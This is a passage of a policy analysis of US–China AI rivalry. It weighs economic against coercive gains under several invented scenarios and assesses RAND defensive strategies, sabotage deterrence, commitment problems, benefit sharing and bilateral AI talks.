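**A year or more ahead, fast growth, open trade.** The rival is 18 months behind, and AI adds 16 points a year, as in Latham-Proença's central scenario. The rival keeps copying, so the lag stays the same. The leader's chance of extracting the concession is 0.6 without defences and 0.3 with them.

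**A bloc that blocks diffusion.** The leader and its partners stop their technology from spreading, and growth speeds up as economies get bigger, as in Davidson's model. By year 30 the leader produces six times as much as the rival. The leader's wealth raises its chance of success to 0.8, and the poorer rival's defences cut that chance only to 0.5.

**A sudden weapons breakthrough.** Output and lag are the same as with a seven-month lead, but AI now lets the leader find the rival's submarines and mobile missiles. The leader thinks a failed attack would bring nuclear retaliation only 5 per cent of the time, and it has a 0.6 chance of winning domination worth 1,000. The breakthrough also makes the rival's spending on defence a tenth as effective. If the rival restores its ability to retaliate and hardens its networks, the leader's chance of winning domination falls to 0.3 and retaliation is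 certain again.

**States without nuclear protection.** The other state is three years behind in AI, has no nuclear ally and controls something worth 1,000, such as a strategic strait. The leader's economy is 20 times as large. AI adds 2 percentage points a year to growth. The leader cares little about outgrowing such a small state, so outgrowing it by 1 per cent is worth only 1. Defences cut the chance that coercion succeeds from 0.6 to 0.3.

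| | Months ahead | A year or more ahead | Blocked diffusion | Weapons breakthrough | No nuclear protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag in using AI | 7 months | 18 months | 16 years 8 months | 7 months | 3 years |
| Lead that AI adds | 1.2% | 27% | 300% | 1.2% | 6% |
| Positional gain | 12 | 270 | 3,000 | 12 | 6 |
| Break-even chance | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Coercive gain, no defences | 6 | 34 | 62 | 474 | 574 |
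| Coercive gain, with defences | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 262 |
| Larger kind | Positional, narrowly | Positional | Positional | Coercive | Coercive |
| Share of all gains that defences deny | 34% | 11% | 1% | 98% | 54% |
| Rival's defence burden | 2.3% of output | 2.9% | 9% | 23% | 32% |
| Nearest published view | Mazarr; Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Delaney, on the costs of dominating | Davidson | Hendrycks and colleagues; Delaney's 70% | Fearon, on non-nuclear states |

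With a lead of months, both gains are small and nearly equal. If the chance of success were 0.45 instead of 0.4, the coercive gain would rise to 13 and become the larger one. Defence also takes few resources here. The British institute treats the delay before open models catch up as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to repair their systems. A Chinese company may not have access to those models, so the delay can leave it exposed.

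When the lead is longer and growth is fast, coercion is worth several times more than before, but the economic gain increases by a much larger factor, so perfect defences remove only a ninth of the total. Delaney's point about lost trade and growth also counts most against a confrontation in this case.

Blocking diffusion has by far the largest payoff in the table, but that figure assumes a 300 per cent lead is worth exactly thirty times a 10 per cent lead, and few governments would value it that way. Even at a tenth of the assumed value, the positional gain would be 300, compared with a coercive gain of 62. Wealth could also make domination possible. If it gave the leader a 0.9 chance of a successful disarming strike, the attempt would be worth 390, even though failure would certainly bring nuclear retaliation.

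ChinaTalk's article reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation lets the Chinese companies recover about half of that lead. Stopping distillation completely would therefore roughly double the lag, from about seven months to 13. If AI added 16 points a year to growth, and the lag in use grew as much as the lag in models, the economic lead would widen from about 10 to about 19 per cent.

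That is valuable to the leader but far below 300 per cent. To get there, the leader would also need accelerating growth, as in Davidson's model, and would have to close many other channels. ChinaTalk's article lists stolen secrets, research that American companies publish, and training data that Chinese companies can buy more cheaply a few months later. Anthropic says its new safeguards appear to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects people to find ways around them.

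Defences are most valuable, but also most doubtful, in the weapons breakthrough scenario. They could deny the leader nearly all its gains, but only if the rival builds them before the leader acts. They would also cost 23 per cent of the rival's output, close to the share North Korea spends on its military, unless the rival found cheaper countermeasures such as decoys.

A state without nuclear protection can't deny as much, because the prize is so large that 262 of the 574 remains. The burden is 32 per cent if the leader aims all its forces at this one state, and about 3 per cent if it aims a tenth of them. An ally would help more, since a 10 per cent chance of a protector's nuclear reply, as in the earlier example, would make the attempt worth 374 without defences and nothing with them.

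### Assumptions that change the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the point at which the other kind of gain becomes larger. "Retaliation fails" means the leader sees only a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear reply, as in the breakthrough case, and tries for domination.

| Scenario | Lag | Growth from AI | Nuclear retaliation | Value of a 1% lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
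| Months ahead | Under 3.6 months | Under 1 point a year | Retaliation fails | Under 5 |
| A year or more ahead | Under 2.5 months | Under 2.2 points | Retaliation fails | Under 1.3 |
| Blocked diffusion | Rival copies over 93% of the leader's growth advantage | No change | No change | Under 0.2 |
| Weapons breakthrough | Over 19 years | Over 66 points | Chance of a nuclear reply above 28% | Over 400 |
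| No nuclear protection | Over 95 years | Over 64 points | Chance of an ally's nuclear reply above 28% | Over 93 |

The survival of nuclear retaliation matters most because defensible values for it change the answer in four of the five scenarios. An analyst unsure whether Pimpale or Fearon is right about disarming strikes should therefore settle on a range of survival values before refining anything else.

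Errors in measuring the lag matter less than the attention they get suggests. If the LessWrong post is right that the true gap is nearly twice as long, the lead is 14 months instead of seven, and with ordinary growth it is worth 24 instead of 12. If the lag stayed at seven months but AI's contribution to growth rose from 2 points a year to 16, the lead would be worth 98.

The last column measures how much the leader values economic rank for its own sake. In the case closest to the present, a leader that valued each 1 per cent at 4 instead of 10 would gain more from coercion than from growth, so two officials who agree on every fact could still disagree about which gain is larger. In the breakthrough case, no plausible value placed on rank changes the result.

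Suppose an analyst planning for all of these scenarios gives a 70 per cent probability to a lead of months, 15 to the longer lead with fast growth, 5 to blocked diffusion and 10 to a weapons breakthrough. These weights leave out a state without nuclear protection, which is a different kind of rival and needs its own estimate. The expected positional gain is then about 200 and the expected coercive gain about 60. The coercive gain is 23 per cent of the total, and defences deny nearly all of it.

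These averages depend heavily on the least likely cases. Blocked diffusion has a weight of 5 per cent but contributes 150 of the positional 200, and the breakthrough contributes 47 of the coercive 60. If the analyst considered only the lead of months and the breakthrough, the expected coercive gain would exceed the positional one whenever the chance of a breakthrough was above about 1.3 per cent.

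### How governments react to a lead

The estimates assume that governments know which scenario they are in. Mazarr reports that American officials and AI leaders think they are ahead and can stay there. By the accounts he has seen, most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, not a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They think that using AI matters as much as having the best model, and that freely available Chinese models will win influence abroad. So neither government is acting as though a weapons breakthrough were near.

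Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might be caught by surprise. Delaney's 70 per cent reflects his expectation that Beijing will pay much closer attention as AI becomes more capable.

People can also greatly overestimate how much a rival has narrowed a lead. In January 2025 the release of a strong model by DeepSeek persuaded many Americans that China had caught up, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Nearly two years later the best Chinese models were still about six months behind.

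On a visit to Washington, Qian kept hearing that the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could slow down. When Qian asked how far would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian also quotes Amodei, who wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to be careful. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts".

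If officials always want a larger lead, a rival's defences will do little to slow them. Whether American defences would reassure them depends on why they want it. Amodei's reason is that an unpaced Chinese programme might overtake American companies that had slowed down, which is largely a fear of what China could then do. Defences that the United States trusted would ease part of that fear, because the officials are worried about Chinese coercion. No defence would reassure an official who simply wants to stay first.

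The rival may not be able to tell a harmless lead from a dangerous one. The lead of months and the weapons breakthrough have the same lag and the same output, and differ only in something the leader would try to hide. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues have argued that intelligence about the other side's AI would rarely be reliable enough to justify an attack, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment of danger. They warn that governments trying to spot that moment would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". A rival that sees even a small chance of the breakthrough has reason to build defences against it years in advance, while the measured gap is still a few months and the leader's gains are mostly economic.

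## Choosing policies for each kind of gain

In 2026, RAND researchers published three strategies that rely on resilience instead of threats of sabotage. An analyst can ask which of the sorted payoffs each one would deny. A strategy also needs to offer something to a country that fears its rival's economy will outgrow its own and leave it far behind.

### Three defensive strategies

Mazarr's strategy, published early in the year, is called Resilient Equilibrium and has four elements. First, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. Second, the United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes, partly to trace attacks and notice accidents early. Third, it would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.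 The fourth element, which Mazarr considers the most important, is resilience, which includes dispersed and hardened data centres, much better cybersecurity, and a population that knows how to manage when systems fail.

Resilience of this kind would deny many coercive payoffs, such as concessions won by threatening a blackout, but it does nothing about gains in growth, knowledge or prestige. Mazarr recognises that a state may fear economic as well as military subjugation, and he answers partly that AI will advance in small steps and partly that the United States should keep up. Keeping up limits the other side's positional gains by competing for them rather than by defending against them, so only a country with enough money, chips and researchers can do it. If both countries follow this advice, they will go on racing, since neither can easily tell whether the other wants to stay level or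 pull ahead.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. The name comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack meant absorbing it without having to retaliate at once. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the road to AGI to unmapped rapids, where a crew has limited control and must mainly keep the boat upright. Their model is the change in the nuclear rivalry between the 1950s, when each superpower feared a surprise attack, and the late 1960s, when both had forces that could survive one and leaders had more time to think in a crisis.

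Rideout would deny the gains from sabotage and sudden new weapons, but its two main measures would not stop a rival from becoming much richer. It isn't a plan for winning the race or slowing it down, and its summary covers conflict rather than growth.

Jackson borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. Jackson expects AI agents to make such failures more common, so he advises countries to maximise the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents and misuse. If AI adds 10 points a year to the leader's growth but disruption subtracts 4, while the rival gains 8 and loses 1, the rival grows a point a year faster despite having weaker AI.

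Of the three strategies, this one is the most relevant to economic eclipse, because it gives a country that lost the race to AGI a way to catch up. There is currently room to gain an advantage this way. In a Deloitte survey Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. But the leader can learn to manage accidents too. If AI failures turn out to be rare and cheap, Jackson expects resilience to do little more than protect profit margins and market positions.

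| Strategy | Coercive gains it would deny | Gains it leaves | What it offers against economic eclipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient Equilibrium | Blackmail by cyberattack, sabotage of AI projects | Growth, knowledge, prestige | Continued investment in AI, which is not a defence |
| AGI Rideout | Sabotage, sudden military advantages | Growth, knowledge, prestige | Nothing directly |
| Jackson's resilience | Attacks that work by disrupting AI-dependent systems | Growth, if the leader manages accidents equally well | Smaller losses from accidents and misuse |

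All three strategies are addressed to the United States, which is ahead by most measures. Defensive denial reduces what the leader stands to gain only if the rival is hard to harm, and securing the American power grid does not protect China's. American defences could still make the race less intense by easing American fears of Chinese coercion.

Hardened data centres could also encourage the United States to race. In the first worked example, a leader facing a 0.5 chance of sabotage and a prize of 70 expected to gain 35 and lose 30. If hardening cut the chance of sabotage to 0.2, it would expect to gain 56 and lose 12. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a country can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. So a strategy to reduce the leader's reasons to race requires China to build similar defences and Washington to accept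 them.

### The commitment problem

Defences that make a rival hard to harm give the leader less reason to race and the rival less reason to attack while it still can. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why a state might want to attack early even when both sides would be better off with a deal.

In an invented example, two states that are equally strong today dispute something worth 100 now and another 300 in later years. If the rival fights now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning the whole 400 and loses 20 either way, so war is worth 0.5 × 400 − 20 = 180 to it. If it waits, the leader's AI will cut its chance of winning a later war to 0.1. That war would be worth only 0.1 × 300 − 20 = 10 to the rival, so the leader would never have to offer it more than 10 of the later 300. Even if the leader hands over all of today's 100, the rival can expect only 110 from peace,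 so it does better to attack now.

Both states would prefer an equal split of the 400 to war, because the leader also expects only 180 from fighting. But the leader would have to promise the rival 100 of the later 300, and nothing would force it to keep that promise once it is far stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can lead to war even when each state knows everything about the other's strength and intentions.

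Defences can solve the problem as long as the rival fears only force. If they keep the rival as strong later as it is today, a later war is worth 0.5 × 300 − 20 = 130 to it, and the leader has to offer that much. The rival can then get up to 230 from peace, more than the 180 it expects from war.

Now suppose that the rival would lose another 120 in rank and markets if it were outgrown, whatever its defences, and that winning a war now would prevent this. Peace is then worth at most 230 − 120 = 110. War is worth 180 − 60 = 120, because the rival has an even chance of avoiding the loss, so it attacks even though its defences are excellent.

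This result depends on a large economic decline. With a loss of 90 instead of 120, peace would be worth 140 and war 135. The example also sets the cost of fighting at only 20, which is unrealistically low for a war between nuclear powers. Thirty years after his article, Fearon sees less reason for extreme measures against a state that gets AGI first, because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive.

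A rival may not see it that way. Mueller thinks that Chinese leaders who expected a decisive loss might feel something like the desperation that led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941. But he also thinks they may have no interest in attacking, because they could let the Americans reach AGI first and expect to make better use of it. A state that expects to catch up in ten years has far less reason to take risks now than one that expects never to recover. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself.

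### Whether threats of sabotage are credible

MAIM is supposed to work against growth as well as weapons, because a wrecked AI project produces neither. It is therefore the only deterrent strategy that could deny positional gains, provided the other side believes the threat.

Mazarr doesn't think MAIM would work. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack, so the threat would fail against the project that most needed stopping. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM requires both sides to keep a first strike ready.

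Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics of the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that states can't trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. On this view, a state that gives up the threat of sabotage has to rely on its rival's goodwill. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider whether a state could deliberately earn such trust.

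The original proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues also contains a partial answer to Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets. They would start with covert tampering, which a state can do without destroying every data centre. Covert sabotage is more credible because the saboteur sacrifices less. Mueller observes that a state losing the race might even accept retaliation in kind, as a chess player might give up a rook to take a queen. But he also notes that attacks small enough to hide tend to do less damage.

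Critics and defenders are therefore partly talking about different acts. Covert tampering that delays a project by months seems credible, and both sides may already expect it. A campaign to stop the other country's AI for good is much less credible, especially if the only grievance is that the other economy is growing faster. A delay of a few months shortens a lead that may last for decades by only those few months, so sabotage does little to stop a rival from pulling ahead economically, even when the threat works.

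### Tools for the gains that defence leaves

Mueller uses "reassure and reward" for policies that make peace more attractive rather than attack less attractive. These are the main candidates for dealing with positional gains, since they can change how much the rival loses by falling behind.

**Access to models and markets.** If the leader sells its AI to the rival at competitive prices, the rival's firms may keep most of the benefit, and the gap between the economies narrows. Mueller lists technology exchange between American and Chinese firms as one possibility. The rival also shares in the new wealth of the leader's citizens if it can sell them its cars and robots.

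The leader gives up part of its lead by sharing its technology. Mueller warns that sharing reduces a rival's suspicion but increases its ability to attack. Access also makes the rival dependent, which gives the leader leverage because it can withhold that access. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they are continuing and conditional on good behaviour. Such rewards worry the rival for the same reason they are useful to the leader. Models that the rival can download and keep avoid this dependence, but the leader can't take them back if the rival misuses them.

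**Benefit sharing.** The leader could instead transfer some of its gains directly. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies promise to give away a share of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of world output. A company gives up little by signing, because it will probably never reach the threshold.

Closing a large gap between countries would take much more. In the growth model's invented economies, the leader produces 600 and the rival 100 in year 30. A rival willing to spend 5 per cent of its output on defence could withstand a leader with about 3.3 times its output. To reach that ratio, the leader would have to give the rival about 63 a year, or a tenth of the leader's output. The leader would still be nine times as rich as when it started. But the Marshall Plan, which helped to rebuild Western Europe after 1948, cost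 the United States only a little over 1 per cent of its output a year, and the money went to friendly countries.

The commitment problem applies here too, because a leader that no longer fears its rival can stop paying. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how such a bargain can succeed only in part. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to get them, in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear states to pursue disarmament. Most non-nuclear states have complied, but the nuclear states still have their arsenals. Paying in advance avoids the risk that the leader will break its promise. In the example where the rival valued peace at 110 and war at 120, a transfer of 20 before the leader pulled ahead would be enough to keep the peace, but a promise to transfer 20 afterwards might not be.

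A leader can recognise its rival's status by treating it as an equal partner in writing rules for AI, even if the rival's models are worse. The leader gives up little by doing this, and it can protect the rival's standing as an AI power, though not first place. But recognition is easy to withdraw, and Washington's treatment of Russia after 2001 suggests that a state that feels cheated of it may become more hostile. Politicians who have promised voters victory in a race will also find it awkward to call the other side an equal. Recognition doesn't help a rival whose complaint is that its factories are closing.

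**Promises of restraint.** Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. They point out that incentives to keep such a promise may look large today but be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly more powerful, and that its leaders may change their minds or be replaced once domination is within reach.

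Spending money to look peaceful doesn't work well. Suppose that avoiding an early attack is worth 100 to a leader that would never destroy its rival and 1,000 to one that plans to. The aggressive leader would pay any sum the peaceful one would, so the rival can't tell from the payment which kind of leader it faces. A public promise is somewhat better, because breaking it damages a government's reputation, but a dominant state might not care what others think. Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, where the United States would hand over assets in advance and lose them if it broke its word. The assets would have to be worth more than domination, though, and governments have almost no experience with such arrangements.

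Another proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that tell AI systems how to behave. If the systems then reliably refused to help subjugate another country, the United States couldn't use them for that even if it wanted to. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival would find it hard to check that the United States had no secret system without the rule.

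Partial reassurance may still be enough. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could make a country dominant, a 50 per cent chance that this country would be the United States, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use that power to destroy the rival's independence. The combined chance is about 12 per cent. If American promises cut the last figure to 20 per cent, the combined chance falls to 5 per cent. The promises also don't need to last for ever if the rival expects to catch up.

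But these promises address coercive payoffs, and Patell and Guest even describe a restrained United States as one that could use AI to "outgrow and out-innovate its adversaries". A rival that fears only for its survival might accept that, since a promise of restraint covers the danger that the leader's wealth will turn into coercion. A rival that minds being poorer or less important gets nothing from it. (Defences have the same limitation, but they have the advantage that the rival controls them.)

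A government therefore has to combine tools. Defences and promises of restraint both reduce fear of coercion, and the defences still work if the promises are broken. Early access, trade and transfers can narrow the economic gap, but they also reduce the leader's lead. An American administration that values that lead as highly as recent ones have will probably offer very little of the three, unless it also fears what a desperate rival might do.

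### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Whether two governments could agree to any of this depends on what each would do if it expected the other to hold back. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it doubts that the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

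Katzke and Futerman argue from the assumptions of people who want to race, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If so, racing risks a war with a rival that won't accept defeat. It also makes developers more likely to lose control of their AI, and a government that kept control would hold enough power to threaten liberal democracy at home. They conclude that even a country that expected to win should prefer an agreement.

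Philip Root's game models for RAND, published in June 2026, begin instead with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries choose sabotage. Repeating the game often helps players cooperate, because each can punish the other later, but in Root's models it made the competition worse. He found conditions that could support cooperation on keeping dangerous AI from spreading only when he added dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

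The two accounts are more similar than they seem, because both make cooperation depend on how bad the shared dangers are compared with what a country could gain by racing alone. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 60 to each side. A country that races alone gains its coercive and positional payoffs, the other side loses the same amount, and both lose 30 from the risk of catastrophe. If both race, neither gets ahead and each loses 40. The coercive payoff is 30, or zero if both sides have good defences.

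| Case (invented values) | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences, positional payoff 20 | 60 | 80 | −20 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Defences, positional payoff 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 20 | Trust dilemma |
| Defences, positional payoff 40 | 60 | 70 | −10 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Defences turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma when the positional payoff is smaller than the harm from the shared danger. When the payoff is larger, a state still does better by racing alone, and an agreement needs a way to make cheating unprofitable. Katzke and Futerman's argument is most open to doubt here, because they assume that the prize is military. A government that expected mostly economic gains might see less risk of war and more reason to go first.

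In a trust dilemma, each country needs to be able to see what the other is doing. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, finds that a state can't prove it is holding back until it can monitor its own AI industry, for example through registers of computing power and audits of data centres. In their model, fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but only a good chance of detection deters a country whose sole aim is to reach AGI first. The threat of punishment also weakens as AGI approaches, because little time remains to carry it out.

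Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend devising penalties that take effect after AGI arrives and agreeing on them early. One possible penalty is for a cheater to forfeit its share of the leader's future profits. Benefit sharing would then narrow the gap and give each side something to lose by cheating, but a cheater that had already won might refuse to accept the penalty.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

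American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls the agreement modest but says it could be a foundation for mutual restraint. It argues that both countries want to avoid an accidental war, and that neither can manage alone the danger of amateurs using AI to build weapons of mass destruction.

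The talks broadened in 2026. After President Trump met Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build.

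These measures mostly address shared payoffs, since an AI accident or a mistaken nuclear launch would hurt both countries. The nuclear agreement also bears slightly on coercion, because it makes retaliation a little more predictable. None of them settles who gets the growth. Governments have dealt with that question in trade negotiations, where they have used chips and rare earths as leverage. A rival that feared economic eclipse would have to seek relief there, and the deals so far have lasted about a year each. The dialogue gives China some recognition as an equal, which may matter more to Beijing than the agenda does.

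### A checklist for judging a denial strategy

Someone who reads a new proposal for stability through defence could ask six questions.

1. **Whose defences does it build?** Only the rival's defences shrink the leader's prize. The leader's own defences protect it from the rival, and may make racing safer for it.
2. **Which coercive payoffs does it deny, and by how much?** The leader's chance of success over a whole campaign has to fall below its break-even chance. Mueller adds that denial deters only if attacking costs something, because an attacker with nothing to lose can keep trying at very long odds.
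3. **Will the defences still work when the leader is several times richer?** If they cost the rival a growing share of its output, they only buy time.
4. **What does it offer a rival that expects to be outgrown?** If the answer is nothing, the strategy depends on that rival being patient, or on its being too frightened of war to act.
5. **Do both governments believe in it?** A leader that thinks it can break the defences will still race.
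6. **Which assumption would ruin it if it were wrong?** Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, examines seven typical strategies for superintelligence, including moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each depends on assumptions that nobody has settled. He warns that a country can lose options by committing to one too early or too late. For a denial strategy, the assumption to check first is that the leader's AI can't find the rival's nuclear forces.
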